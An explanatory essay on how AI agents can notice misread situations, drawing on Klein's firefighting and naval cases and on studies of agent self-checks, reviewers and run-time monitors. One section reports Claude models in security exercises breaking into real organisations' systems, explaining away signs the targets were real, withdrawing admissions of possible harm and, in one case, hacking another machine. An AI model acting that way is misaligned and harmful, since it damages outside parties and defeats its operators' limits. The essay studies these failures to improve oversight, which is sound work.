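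In one example, the user wants to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earphone each. An agent that only connects the earphones has done what the user asked. But the sound is in stereo, with the balance set far to the right, so one of them would hardly hear the podcast. An agent that reads the audio settings will find this and can correct it.

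The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the 56 scenarios that involved irreversible actions, such as deleting files without checking for backups, at 50%. These percentages understate how the models would do on ordinary requests, because the researchers discarded any scenario that every model passed. They also read 156 partly successful runs in which the agent could have found the missing information. One of the main patterns was that the agent acted on what it could see at the start and never explored.

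Extended reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about a point and a half, well within the margin of error, and it did nothing for the other models or made them slightly worse. One would expect this if the agent lacked a fact, because it can't deduce a phone's balance setting, or that "customers" is a view, however long it reasons.

### A procedure for unfamiliar ground

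These findings support a short routine for an agent about to act on a system it doesn't know well:

1. Look for signs that the situation is new, such as a product or version with no documentation, names that don't follow the usual pattern, or an early guess that failed.
2. Inspect whatever the plan depends on before predicting anything about it.
3. Take small steps that can be undone, and look at the real result of each one before taking the next.
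4. If inspection leaves an important question open, ask someone who knows the system, and do so before any step that can't be undone.

Inspecting first has the best support in agents, from Roig's tests. The wording of the instruction probably matters. Roig's version told the agent to begin by inspecting the structure, whether or not it was unsure. An agent told to "inspect anything unfamiliar" would skip "customers", because it looks ordinary. If the instruction were instead to read the definition of every table it plans to use, the agent would see that "customers" is a view that leaves out closed accounts.

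Looking for signs of novelty is harder, and none of these studies tested it as a separate step. If an agent is just as confident in unfamiliar situations, asking it whether the situation feels new won't help much. It's safer to use signs that the harness can check without asking the agent. For example, the harness can stop the agent if its plan names a table whose definition it hasn't opened.

Inspection also fails if the agent misreads what it sees. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive, CAPTCHA-like puzzles. Misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of the failures, most often because the model misjudged depth in a 3D scene. On some puzzles, the model received a new screenshot after every action and could have corrected itself, but misreading still caused 85 of the 129 failures. Reading table definitions as text is easier, but an agent that operates a database through screenshots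 should confirm important facts in some other way.

Small steps limit the damage from a mistake, and the crews at the pumping station had to learn by trying because they couldn't predict the outcome. But small steps reveal a mistake only if the result shows it and the agent reads the result correctly. In the simulated kitchen, the updates didn't show latent failures. Similarly, an agent that copied a hundred rows from "customers" would see a hundred correct rows. To find a mistake that the rows don't show, it would have to compare them with something independent, such as the number of accounts the company has ever opened.

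The pumping station fire provides good evidence for asking for help, but these agent tests provide little. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter didn't let their agents ask the user anything, because many automated assistants work without anyone to ask. The fire also shows that the choice of helper matters. The first outside team were called experts but failed, while the second had handled fires of that kind. An agent with a question about the company's database should ask whoever maintains it, and the question should be specific enough that only someone who knows the system can answer it. For example, "Does 'customers' include people who have closed their accounts, and if not, where are they?" is better than "Is it safe to copy the customer table?", which is easy to answer with a quick yes.

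## Stating expectations and acting when they fail

An agent can still misread a situation after inspecting the system and questioning the person who maintains it, but it has another chance to notice the mistake once the work starts. In the recognition-primed model, an expert who recognises a situation also knows what should happen next. If something else happens, the expert has reason to think the first reading was wrong.

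The captain of the cruiser that the Iranian jets were circling used an expectation this way. According to Klein, he decided that the pilots were only harassing him and would eventually leave. But he also told his crew to watch for a sudden turn away from the ship, which would show he was wrong, because a pilot turns like that just after firing a missile.

### Fires that behaved unexpectedly

A lieutenant in *Sources of Power* led his crew into a one-storey house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it twice, but it flared up again each time, and they retreated a few steps. The living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it. It was also very quiet, and a fire that gives off so much heat is normally noisy. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong but couldn't say what, and he ordered everyone out. Then the floor they had been standing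 on collapsed.

The main fire was in the basement, directly under them. The water never reached it, the heat was rising through the floor, and the floor muffled the noise. The lieutenant hadn't known the house had a basement. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception until Klein's questions brought out what he had noticed.

He was right to leave before he had a better explanation. When an expectation fails, a person learns that something is wrong with their account but not what the right one is. That was enough here, because getting out was the safe choice whatever the cause. Still, the story is memorable because the floor fell in, so we can't use it to judge how often officers pull their crews out of houses that would have stood, or how often they miss the same signs.

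Klein and colleagues describe a fire officer at a plastics factory who had a more exact expectation. He saw smoke coming only from the front of the building and had his crew aim their hoses at its source. Water that hits the heart of a fire turns to steam, so he expected the smoke to whiten within 30 to 60 seconds. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Firefighters on the roof then told him that a section at the back felt spongy. All roofs feel spongy to beginners, so he went up to feel it himself, and he ordered everyone off.

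The longer account of this fire in the same report doesn't mention that the captain expected the smoke to whiten. It says he realised how big the building was only when he climbed onto the roof and saw a large section that wasn't visible from the front. The whitening smoke is a good example of an expectation with a deadline, but we can't be sure it was what revealed the problem.

The longer account also shows that noticing a problem isn't enough. The captain radioed his findings to the district chief, who answered only "command clear". The two had seldom worked together, and the captain doubted the chief had understood how bad things were, so he climbed down and explained in person. Smoke then appeared behind the front section, and the chief called for more crews.

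People can also notice that an expectation has failed but misidentify which one. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Michael Riley, the air-defence officer on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*, saw a new radar contact and believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi missile, although American jets of about the same size and speed had been flying the same route. About 40 seconds later, another radar measured the contact's altitude at 1,000 feet, too low for the jets, and he shot down what turned out to be a missile.

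Riley thought he had seen the contact accelerate, but the recording showed no acceleration. An analyst later worked out a likely reason for his alarm. Radar detects a low-flying object later as it leaves the coast, so the missile would have first appeared further out to sea than the jets usually did. If this is right, Riley correctly sensed that something was different but gave the wrong reason. He was also wise to wait for the altitude, because people can feel surprised without knowing the cause.

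### Naming the warning sign in advance

Andrzej Bloch, the economist who imagined Poland's first year of market reforms for Klein, thought they had a 60% chance of success. He also told Klein what would show that they were failing. For example, if the annual inflation rate wasn't below 50% by April, it would be time to start worrying.

This is a better test than a general promise to watch prices because it has a number and a date, and Bloch chose both before he knew the result. He wanted the reforms to succeed, so he might otherwise have found reasons to excuse a rate of 60% in April or to wait until summer. The limit also allowed for a small error in the forecast. Inflation fell well below the limit, so he had no cause for alarm.

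Although Bloch's forecast passed the test set by his inflation limit, he was wrong about unemployment and the exchange rate, which that limit couldn't show. A plan that depends on several things needs a warning sign for each important one.

### Explaining away

People often see a warning and still carry on. They keep their account of the situation by explaining away each piece of evidence against it with a separate excuse. Klein, who cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* on the subject, lists "de minimus" explanations, which make an inconsistency seem too small to matter, among the ways that mental simulation fails. In *Sources of Power*, he describes decision-makers who explained away each sign of a problem and so didn't detect it in time.

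A small calculation shows how this goes wrong. Suppose an officer thinks account A is 20 times as likely as account B. Then something odd happens that is twice as likely under B. The odds for A fall from 20 to 1 to 10 to 1, so it is quite reasonable to keep A. After a second odd event they are 5 to 1, after a third 2.5 to 1, and after a fifth B is ahead. But an officer who excuses each event and then forgets it goes back to 20 to 1 every time. Every excuse seems reasonable, and the officer never changes their mind. (The calculation assumes that the events are independent. Five odd readings from one broken gauge should count as one.)

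### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from a shared civilian and military airport. The crew had an electronic identification that suggested an F-14 fighter. The plane didn't answer radio warnings, was off the centre line of its air corridor, and had left 27 minutes late. Several crew members also reported that it was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing the whole time. The crew of another American ship nearby saw it climb.

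Several behavioural scientists told Congress that biased thinking was to blame. In their view, the crew expected an attack and so thought they saw the aircraft descend as an attacking fighter would.

Klein thinks this is highly speculative and puts more blame on the ship's displays. Altitude appeared as a four-digit number on a side screen full of other numbers, with nothing to show whether it was rising or falling. A crew member had to watch it for perhaps five to ten seconds to see a trend. Someone may have mistaken the plane's distance, which was falling, for its altitude, or typed in an old tracking number that by then belonged to another plane that really was descending.

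These suggestions are also speculative, and they don't rule out bias. An expectation probably has more influence when the true figure is hard to read. Klein himself observes that once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, that belief affected how they thought about the aircraft.

Klein also suggests that the captain compared two stories, one in which the plane was a hostile fighter and one in which it was an airliner. All the evidence seemed to fit a fighter. To believe it was an airliner, the captain would have had to explain why it ignored the warnings, strayed from the centre line, flew into a battle and appeared to descend towards his ship. Klein thinks the captain would probably have fired even with the correct altitude, because the plane kept approaching and a fighter might have kept climbing until it was in range.

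If Klein is right, the *Vincennes* is an awkward example of explaining away. The crew gave up the true account because there was too much evidence against it, and some of that evidence was false. The plane never descended, and the F-14 signal probably came from a military aircraft at the airport. So besides counting discrepancies, someone has to check that each one is real, as Riley had the chance to do with his second radar.

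### Cohen's reply

Marvin Cohen, who worked on extending the recognition-primed model, thinks that explaining away discrepancies is often sensible. Instruments fail and witnesses make mistakes, so a person who dropped an account at the first discrepancy would never keep one for long. He argues that the process usually corrects itself. Each excuse makes the account more complicated, until what Cohen calls snap-back occurs: the person looks back at everything they have dismissed and asks whether another account fits better.

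Klein cites research that found doctors were biased in estimating the chance of pneumonia, but the bias had little effect. A doctor might miss one case a year, and would find the mistake when the patient failed to get better. The doctor can correct the mistake because they expect an improvement and see the patient again in time to act, whereas the *Vincennes* crew had no later chance to correct theirs.

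Snap-back can also come too late. Cohen believes people keep patching their account until they have an alternative, and that they aren't motivated to look for one until they have a lot to explain away. He also warns that people who don't keep track of their patches may not notice how many there are. His training methods therefore make people more aware of how much contrary evidence they have dismissed.

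In one of Cohen's exercises, an officer explains what is going on and is then told that an imaginary crystal ball shows the explanation is wrong, but not why. The officer has to go back through the same evidence and find another explanation, and perhaps another after that. The premortem uses a similar device to test a plan, while Cohen's exercise tests someone's understanding of the present.

The crystal-ball exercise gets people to look for another explanation when they otherwise wouldn't. But it has them assume their first explanation is wrong even when it's correct, so finding a second one isn't a reason to believe it. The exercise helps most when the two explanations make different predictions that someone can check.

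### Models that dismissed signs of the real world

Anthropic found what looks like explaining away in its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they were on the real internet.

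The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When it came across real websites, it wrote that the simulation was very elaborate. It treated outside security companies' automatic scanners as part of the exercise when they reacted to its actions. At one point it wrote that a site's defences looked like the real internet. In its next step, it accepted that going ahead would be wrong if the site was real, but concluded, fairly confidently, that the site was simulated.

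To test whether the model could recognise this evidence, Anthropic showed each result separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real in its written reasoning at only three steps, about 1% of the total. It treated the evidence as simulated at 72% of steps and did not address whether it was real at the rest.

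This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result was real, while the original was busy with its task. The copies also hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave the original a fair reason to suspect a simulation. An internal research model gives a somewhat better comparison, because it spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real. It called 31% of the evidence real, while a fresh copy called 66% real. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

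Anthropic also paused the record of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The share later fell to about 15%, and then almost to zero. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or scaled back what it was doing in only 7%.

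### How close the likeness is

Both people and these models hold on to an account by explaining away each piece of evidence against it separately. People often have a reason to favour their account, and the models did too. Much of their training takes place in simulated settings, so "this is a simulation" had usually been true, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias them towards believing it.

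Their account was also unusually hard to disprove. A good enough simulation looks exactly like the real thing, so almost any result would fit the account. Bloch's forecast ruled out inflation above 50% in April, but Mythos 5 never named a result that would show its surroundings were real, and it never tested them systematically.

Mythos 5 is less like Klein's experts in what drives its actions. The experts act on their explanation, so changing the explanation should change what they do. Mythos 5's excuses may have accompanied its actions without causing them. At one decision point, Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It reliably dropped its original route only when a message stated outright that it had reached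 a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

It is also unclear what the models believed. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. Anthropic now thinks those claims were too strong to base only on what the models wrote. Its tools for interpreting a model's internal activity found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. But these tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

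Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that a company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach its website. When Anthropic asked whether the model had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it didn't have permission. Asking an agent what it bases its account on may therefore work better than asking whether the account is true.

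In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after writing that the setting was simulated. They were correct this time, so the test is a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

### Catching failures during a run

A separate program can monitor an agent for signs of trouble. One such program, *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reads the agent's latest action and its five most recent rounds of reasoning, action and result. If the action is invalid, Sentry prompts the agent for a corrected one. It also checks whether the agent is stuck in a loop or its reasoning is unsupported by the results. When it finds one of these problems, it gives the agent a diagnosis and up to five lessons from similar cases. It then monitors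 the next ten rounds and saves a new lesson only if it classifies the agent as recovered.

The table compares Sentry with the agent working alone and with the best of four other monitoring systems. All of them used the same small language model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test | Agent alone | Best other monitor | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (average reward, maximum 1) | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Everyday apps (checks passed) | 26% | 28% | 39% |
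| Software bugs (fixed) | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Recorded web tasks (steps completed) | 42% | 69% | 74% |

Ji and colleagues tested whether the advice itself helped by taking 200 moments when Sentry had advised an agent and rerunning each one with and without the advice. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it. The final score was better with the advice in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101. Sentry itself judged whether the agent had recovered, but human reviewers agreed with most of the judgements they checked.

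Removing Sentry's check that the agent needed advice did more harm than removing any other part of the system. Without the check, Sentry stepped in too often, and the shopping score fell to 0.14, lower than with no monitor at all. Keeping all the same lessons constantly in front of the agent also hurt performance.

Fixed rules for spotting trouble are hard to write. For example, a competing monitor warned the agent whenever a web page stayed the same after an action. This rescued an agent that was repeating a useless search. In another task, the agent had correctly chosen a product's options, which doesn't change the page, but the warning led it to leave the page and lose its choices. If the agent had written beforehand that it expected the page to stay the same, a monitor could have distinguished the two cases.

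Sentry doesn't ask agents for such predictions, so its results don't show how much they would help. It is also poorly suited to catching an action that runs normally but has the wrong result. For example, a copying job can report success with some rows missing, without any invalid command or repetition.

### A procedure for an agent

An agent can guard against this kind of failure by keeping a written record:

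1. Before each important step, write down the expected result as something measurable, and when to measure it.
2. Set a limit for how far the result may differ, and give a reason for the limit.
3. Take the measurement at the planned time, even if nothing seems wrong.
4. If a result differs but stays within its limit, write down the excuse for it and add one to the count of excuses.
5. Stop when any result passes its limit, or when the count passes the limit set for the whole job.

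The third step matters because some failures give no sign. In the study by Klein and colleagues, foam and flammable liquid from a chemical plant fire drained unseen into the basement of the building next door. Crews discovered the danger only when they took routine gas readings while clearing up, after some units had left.

Suppose the agent is copying its 200 GB table of 40 million rows in 50 batches of 800,000 while customers keep using the website. The database's log shows that the row count never changes by more than 10,000 in an hour. The copy takes a little over an hour, so the agent allows a difference of 20,000 rows. It also sets a limit of three excuses.

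| Measurement | Expected | Limit | Found | Excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection errors | none | 2 | 1 | The script reconnected |
| Space used | 200 GB | 5 GB either way | 196 GB | The new table is more compact |
| Rows in the new table | 40 million | 20,000 either way | 39.2 million | none allowed |

The first two excuses are plausible, and a careful engineer might accept either. The row count is 800,000 short, which is 40 times the limit, so the agent stops. Without a limit, it would be easy to excuse this shortfall too. A 2% gap sounds small, and the figure of 40 million might have been an estimate, or someone might have deleted old accounts during the copy.

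The agent can now use Cohen's exercise by assuming that "the copy is complete" is wrong and looking for another explanation of all three results. The missing rows are exactly one batch, or 2% of the table, and the missing 4 GB is also 2%. If the connection failed during one batch and the script went on to the next, that would explain all three. In that case, 49 batches should be complete and one should be absent, which the other explanations don't predict. The agent counts the rows in each batch, finds the gap and copies that batch again.

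Allowing a difference of 5% would have let the copy pass with up to two million rows missing, but ordinary customer activity would have stopped the job every time if the agent had required an exact match. A developer should look at past jobs before setting the limit on excuses. If successful jobs usually end with four excuses, a limit of three will stop most of them unnecessarily.

The harness should enforce the limits, because an agent may not keep to them. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The harness can compare the row count with the limit itself and block the next step, however persuasive the agent's excuse is. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could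 read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it couldn't.

The agent also needs a way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an option to end a broken task without penalty, the model always took that option within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up after accidentally making its own task impossible, but the command to do so didn't work. The model tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into another organisation's machine. For the database agent, stopping means leaving the website on the old table, keeping both copies, and telling someone that 800,000 rows are missing and that those customers will lose their records if the website switches now.

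## Choosing who checks and measuring whether the check works

A harness can compare a row count with a limit, but it can't judge whether a plan makes sense, so the developer has to choose a checker for that. The agent can review its plan in the conversation where it wrote it. The harness can instead show the plan to the same model in a new conversation, or to a different model. An ordinary program can also test each step's preconditions in turn.

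### What has changed since 2023

Early results on self-checks were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. In a 2024 study by Stechly and others, GPT-4 solved 40% of a set of block-stacking planning puzzles, 55% when it criticised its own plans, and 87% when a program checked them against the rules instead.

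Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) report those figures in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, along with much better results of their own from a 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the rules and its plan, and told it to check each action's preconditions in order and write out the resulting state. If the model found a fault, it planned again using its earlier attempts and criticisms, up to ten times. Success on 600 puzzles rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote of five reviews, and to 91.5% when a program checked the plans instead.

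The instructions mattered a great deal. On a harder set, one review of this kind per plan raised success from 55.7% to 79.5%. When the prompt left out the rules and asked the model to reason through the plan, success rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. The most common remaining error was accepting a bad plan, and rejecting a good one was very rare.

Newer models also check themselves without being told to. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". The phrases appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Some models can check themselves even without training in long reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors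 in the reasoning of openly available models, and the models often corrected the errors.

So the 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule, but agents still miss many of their own mistakes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten agents run three times each on 89 command-line tasks. The researchers took the first complete solution from each run, recreated it in a fresh environment and marked it with the official tests. The agents almost always checked their solution, usually by running something. They noticed 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those. They accepted 90% of the right ones. When they found nothing wrong, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

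GPT-5.5 noticed 50% of its wrong solutions and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 58%, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B noticed 70%. Qwen's higher rate doesn't show that it is a better checker, because each model checked its own mistakes and a weaker model's mistakes are probably easier to spot. The two stronger models also repaired over 70% of the errors they noticed, compared with 24% for Qwen.

### The same conversation or a fresh one

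A model tends to be lenient towards work it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software bugs and rate how correct they were, then ran the projects' tests. When a new conversation presented the patch as a proposal, a working patch had about a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch later in the conversation in which it wrote it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The models mostly overrated patches that failed.

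Models were lenient when the work appeared in their own part of the conversation, but not when they were merely told they had written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated this effect by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training were, on average, 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap.

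But a fresh conversation can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Tsui also tested models on errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared to be someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews in a fresh conversation with reviews in the original one. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song scored each review out of 100, combining how many errors it found with how many of its findings were right. Fresh reviews averaged 28.6 and single reviews in the original conversation averaged 27.1, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7, reliably worse than a fresh one. This test may understate the value of a fresh start because the errors were planted, and in the experiment by Khullar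 and colleagues, the leniency disappeared when another model had written the patch that appeared in the reviewing model's part of the conversation.

Starting afresh also has a drawback, because the reviewer can't see what the user asked for. If a user asks for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds and the design says five minutes, a reviewer who sees only the design has no reason to object. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted this defect and eight others in a design document, and planted defects in 46 more documents in the same way. One reviewer got the document and a scripted record of the conversation behind it, while another, using the same model, got only the document.

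| Kind of defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| The design leaves out an agreed decision | 95% | 62% |
| The design contradicts an agreement | 98% | 0.2% |
| The fault is visible in the document | 87% | 88% |

The 0.2% is no surprise, because Farrag selected contradictions that the document alone wouldn't reveal. The 33-point gap for missing decisions is more informative.

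A harness could try to get both advantages by giving a fresh checker the plan and a list of everything the user asked for, without the agent's reasoning. In Song's test, adding the original request didn't help the fresh reviewer, but few original requests include everything the user and agent later agree on.

### People and their own plans

Many organisations have someone other than the author review a document or program because they believe authors overlook their own mistakes. The evidence on whether people find faults better in others' plans is mostly indirect. Khullar and colleagues cite research in which people kept investing in a failing course of action because they had started it, and came to see their past choices more favourably than the options they had rejected. The chess players who kept looking at the squares that mattered to their first solution had a related problem.

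We can't settle the question by comparing the lawyers, who stayed confident in their own cases, with the students who judged a stranger's plan, because the two groups differed in much more than whose plan it was. A fair test would have authors and outsiders look for faults in the same plan, which none of these studies did. Outsiders might also miss things that only the author knew. The leniency of language models is good evidence about how to set up an agent's check, but it isn't evidence about people.

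### A second model

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a small Gemini model answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each, then gave the same answers to three reviewers. If a reviewer rejected an answer, the first model received the criticism and could revise once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final score |
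|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Reviewing with the same model caught the most errors, but it also rejected a third of the right answers, and its six-point gain could be due to chance. The reviewer from another company caught fewer errors but helped more. The weakest reviewer, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, changed nothing and doubled the cost.

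In this test, the model judged its own work too harshly. One possible reason is that the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so sound reasoning may have looked incomplete.

With only one pair of models, we can't tell whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it came from another family (a line of related models) or because it was a better reviewer. The study by Lu, Teehan and colleagues covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. The improvement was smallest when models reviewed their own answers and largest when the reviewer came from another family. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a closely related model had written it. Most of the problems had one right answer, so the results may not fully apply to plans.

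### A program that tests preconditions

A program applies the same rules to every command, without leniency, and takes almost no compute to run. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents one that checks a shell command before the agent runs it. It tests whether the command is well formed, whether the named tool exists, and whether the tool's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the options test, because help texts can be incomplete or hard to parse. The other two tests caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Althoubi suggests letting those two tests block a command and having the options test only give a warning.

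How an agent writes an action also affects what a program can check. If an agent gives an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, and someone has since added a line above them, the edit will overwrite the wrong text. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced produces an error when there is no match. For the same reason, the database agent should delete a record by its customer number rather than its position in a list.

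In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) used about 250 lines of code to check a simulated household robot's plans. The checker might flag an unmet precondition, for example that the robot hasn't opened the fridge before reaching for a potato. It raised the share of steps the simulator accepted by up to 11 percentage points, but by only two points for a planner that already tested its own preconditions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommended this kind of checker after finding that models often ignored preconditions.

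But a program tests only the rules someone has given it. Deleting the old customer table is a valid command even if the refund program is still writing to it. A cook in the simulated kitchen could also meet every precondition and still contaminate the salad.

The four checkers therefore suit different faults. A developer could reasonably run the program first, then send the plan and the user's requirements to a capable model from another family. If only one model is available, a fresh conversation with it is better for judging the plan's quality. The agent's own review is still useful for comparing the plan with what the user agreed to, because the agent took part in the conversation with the user.

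### How to test a check

Results from mathematics or software design don't guarantee that a check will help a particular agent. A developer can find out with an experiment:

1. Collect tasks like the agent's real work, with faults about as common as usual, and have the agent write a plan for each.
2. Carry out every plan unchanged in a copy of the environment to learn which ones work.
3. Give the same saved plans to each checker, let the agent respond, and carry out the results.
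4. Let an agent without a check spend the same computing budget in another way.
5. Repeat the runs several times.
6. Count the faults caught, false alarms, faults repaired, good plans spoiled and final successes separately.

A test of an agent's self-check needs to use plans the agent wrote itself. When Khullar and colleagues tested a model on another model's patches, its ratings looked almost perfect, even in the setup that made it lenient towards its own patches. A developer who relied on that test would trust the self-check too much.

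A check uses computation that could have gone towards more attempts, so a fair comparison gives both approaches the same amount. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier wrote about 44,800 tokens per problem, while one solution took about 5,300. The solver should therefore get about eight attempts, with its most common answer used as the result. Counting the text the models read as well raises the number of attempts to 19.

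*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) applied this rule to seven methods on two mathematics tests, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. No method was reliably better than repeated attempts using the same amount of computation. Having a model inspect its own work gave worse results in all 18 comparisons, reliably so in ten. In the clearest comparison, two methods selected from the same eight answers. With the smallest model, taking the most common answer beat asking the model to choose the best one by 8 and 11 points. With the largest, the difference was two points or less and could be due to chance.

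These are very small models, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. A trained checker can also do better, and the one in *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) matched or beat majority voting while using fewer tokens. Two good plans for moving a database may have no steps in common, so majority voting can't choose between them. A fairer comparison for checking plans is an agent that uses the same budget for more planning, or for a trial run with a spare database.

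Mirzaei also found that a self-check can fail without anyone noticing. One method retried only if the model judged its answer wrong, and the smallest model judged every answer right, so it never retried. Developers should therefore record how often the check rejects an answer.

Song's experiment shows why the runs need repeating. In the first run, fresh reviews scored 11.5 points higher than single reviews in the original conversation. In the second, they scored 3.6 points lower. An earlier version of the paper, which tested only the first run, reported a clear advantage. The number of tasks matters too. With 150 questions, Mirzaei's comparisons had margins of error of roughly three to six points, so a real two-point improvement from a check could easily have gone undetected.

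### Why more warnings aren't success

Catching a fault helps only if the agent then fixes it. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a second detector raised the share of errors caught on one kind of question from 19% to about 95%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector flagged answers as unreliable without supplying the right value, and the model often replaced one wrong value with another. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), when a model flagged a wrong answer, its replacement was also wrong more than half the time in every group with enough cases. The five models in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) revised wrong answers to one test at least three times as often as right ones, yet their scores improved by almost nothing.

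A longer list of risks is even weaker evidence, because some of the extra items may be wrong or trivial. Farrag measured this by adding imaginary defects to the list that judges compared each review against. For a system with five review stages, counting the findings from every stage rather than just its final report raised the share of real defects found from 45% to 52%. But the judges also credited it with finding more of the imaginary defects, 24 out of 282 instead of 11. The five-stage review took five times as long as a single fresh reviewer, whose reports caught slightly more.

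Lower confidence isn't success either, unless it leads the agent to improve its plans.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans and 100 are faulty. A check flags 50 of the faulty plans and 180 of the 900 sound ones, so 50 of its 230 warnings are correct. A warning therefore raises the chance that a plan is faulty from 10% to about 22%, but nearly four in five warnings are wrong.

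Now suppose the check still flags half of the faulty plans and a fifth of the sound ones, and only the proportion of faulty plans changes. Suppose also that the agent repairs half of the flagged faulty plans, and that it revises every flagged sound plan and breaks one in twenty of them.

| Faulty plans in 1,000 | Faulty plans flagged | Sound plans flagged | Warnings that are right | Plans repaired | Plans spoiled |
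|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 100 | 71% | 125 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 180 | 22% | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 198 | 2.5% | 2 or 3 | 10 |

The check is very useful when half the plans are faulty, but it does more harm than good when only one in a hundred is. A developer who tests it on difficult plans and then uses it on routine ones could easily overestimate how useful it will be. In Althoubi's test, 97.5% of the program's warnings were right, but 80% of the commands were invalid. If only one command in a hundred were invalid, about 9% of the warnings would be right. The two exact tests would still give no false alarms.

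As an agent improves, its warnings about its own work can become less reliable in the same way. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B got 12% of its first solutions right, and 99% of its warnings were correct. GPT-5.5 got 49% right, and 87% of its warnings were correct.

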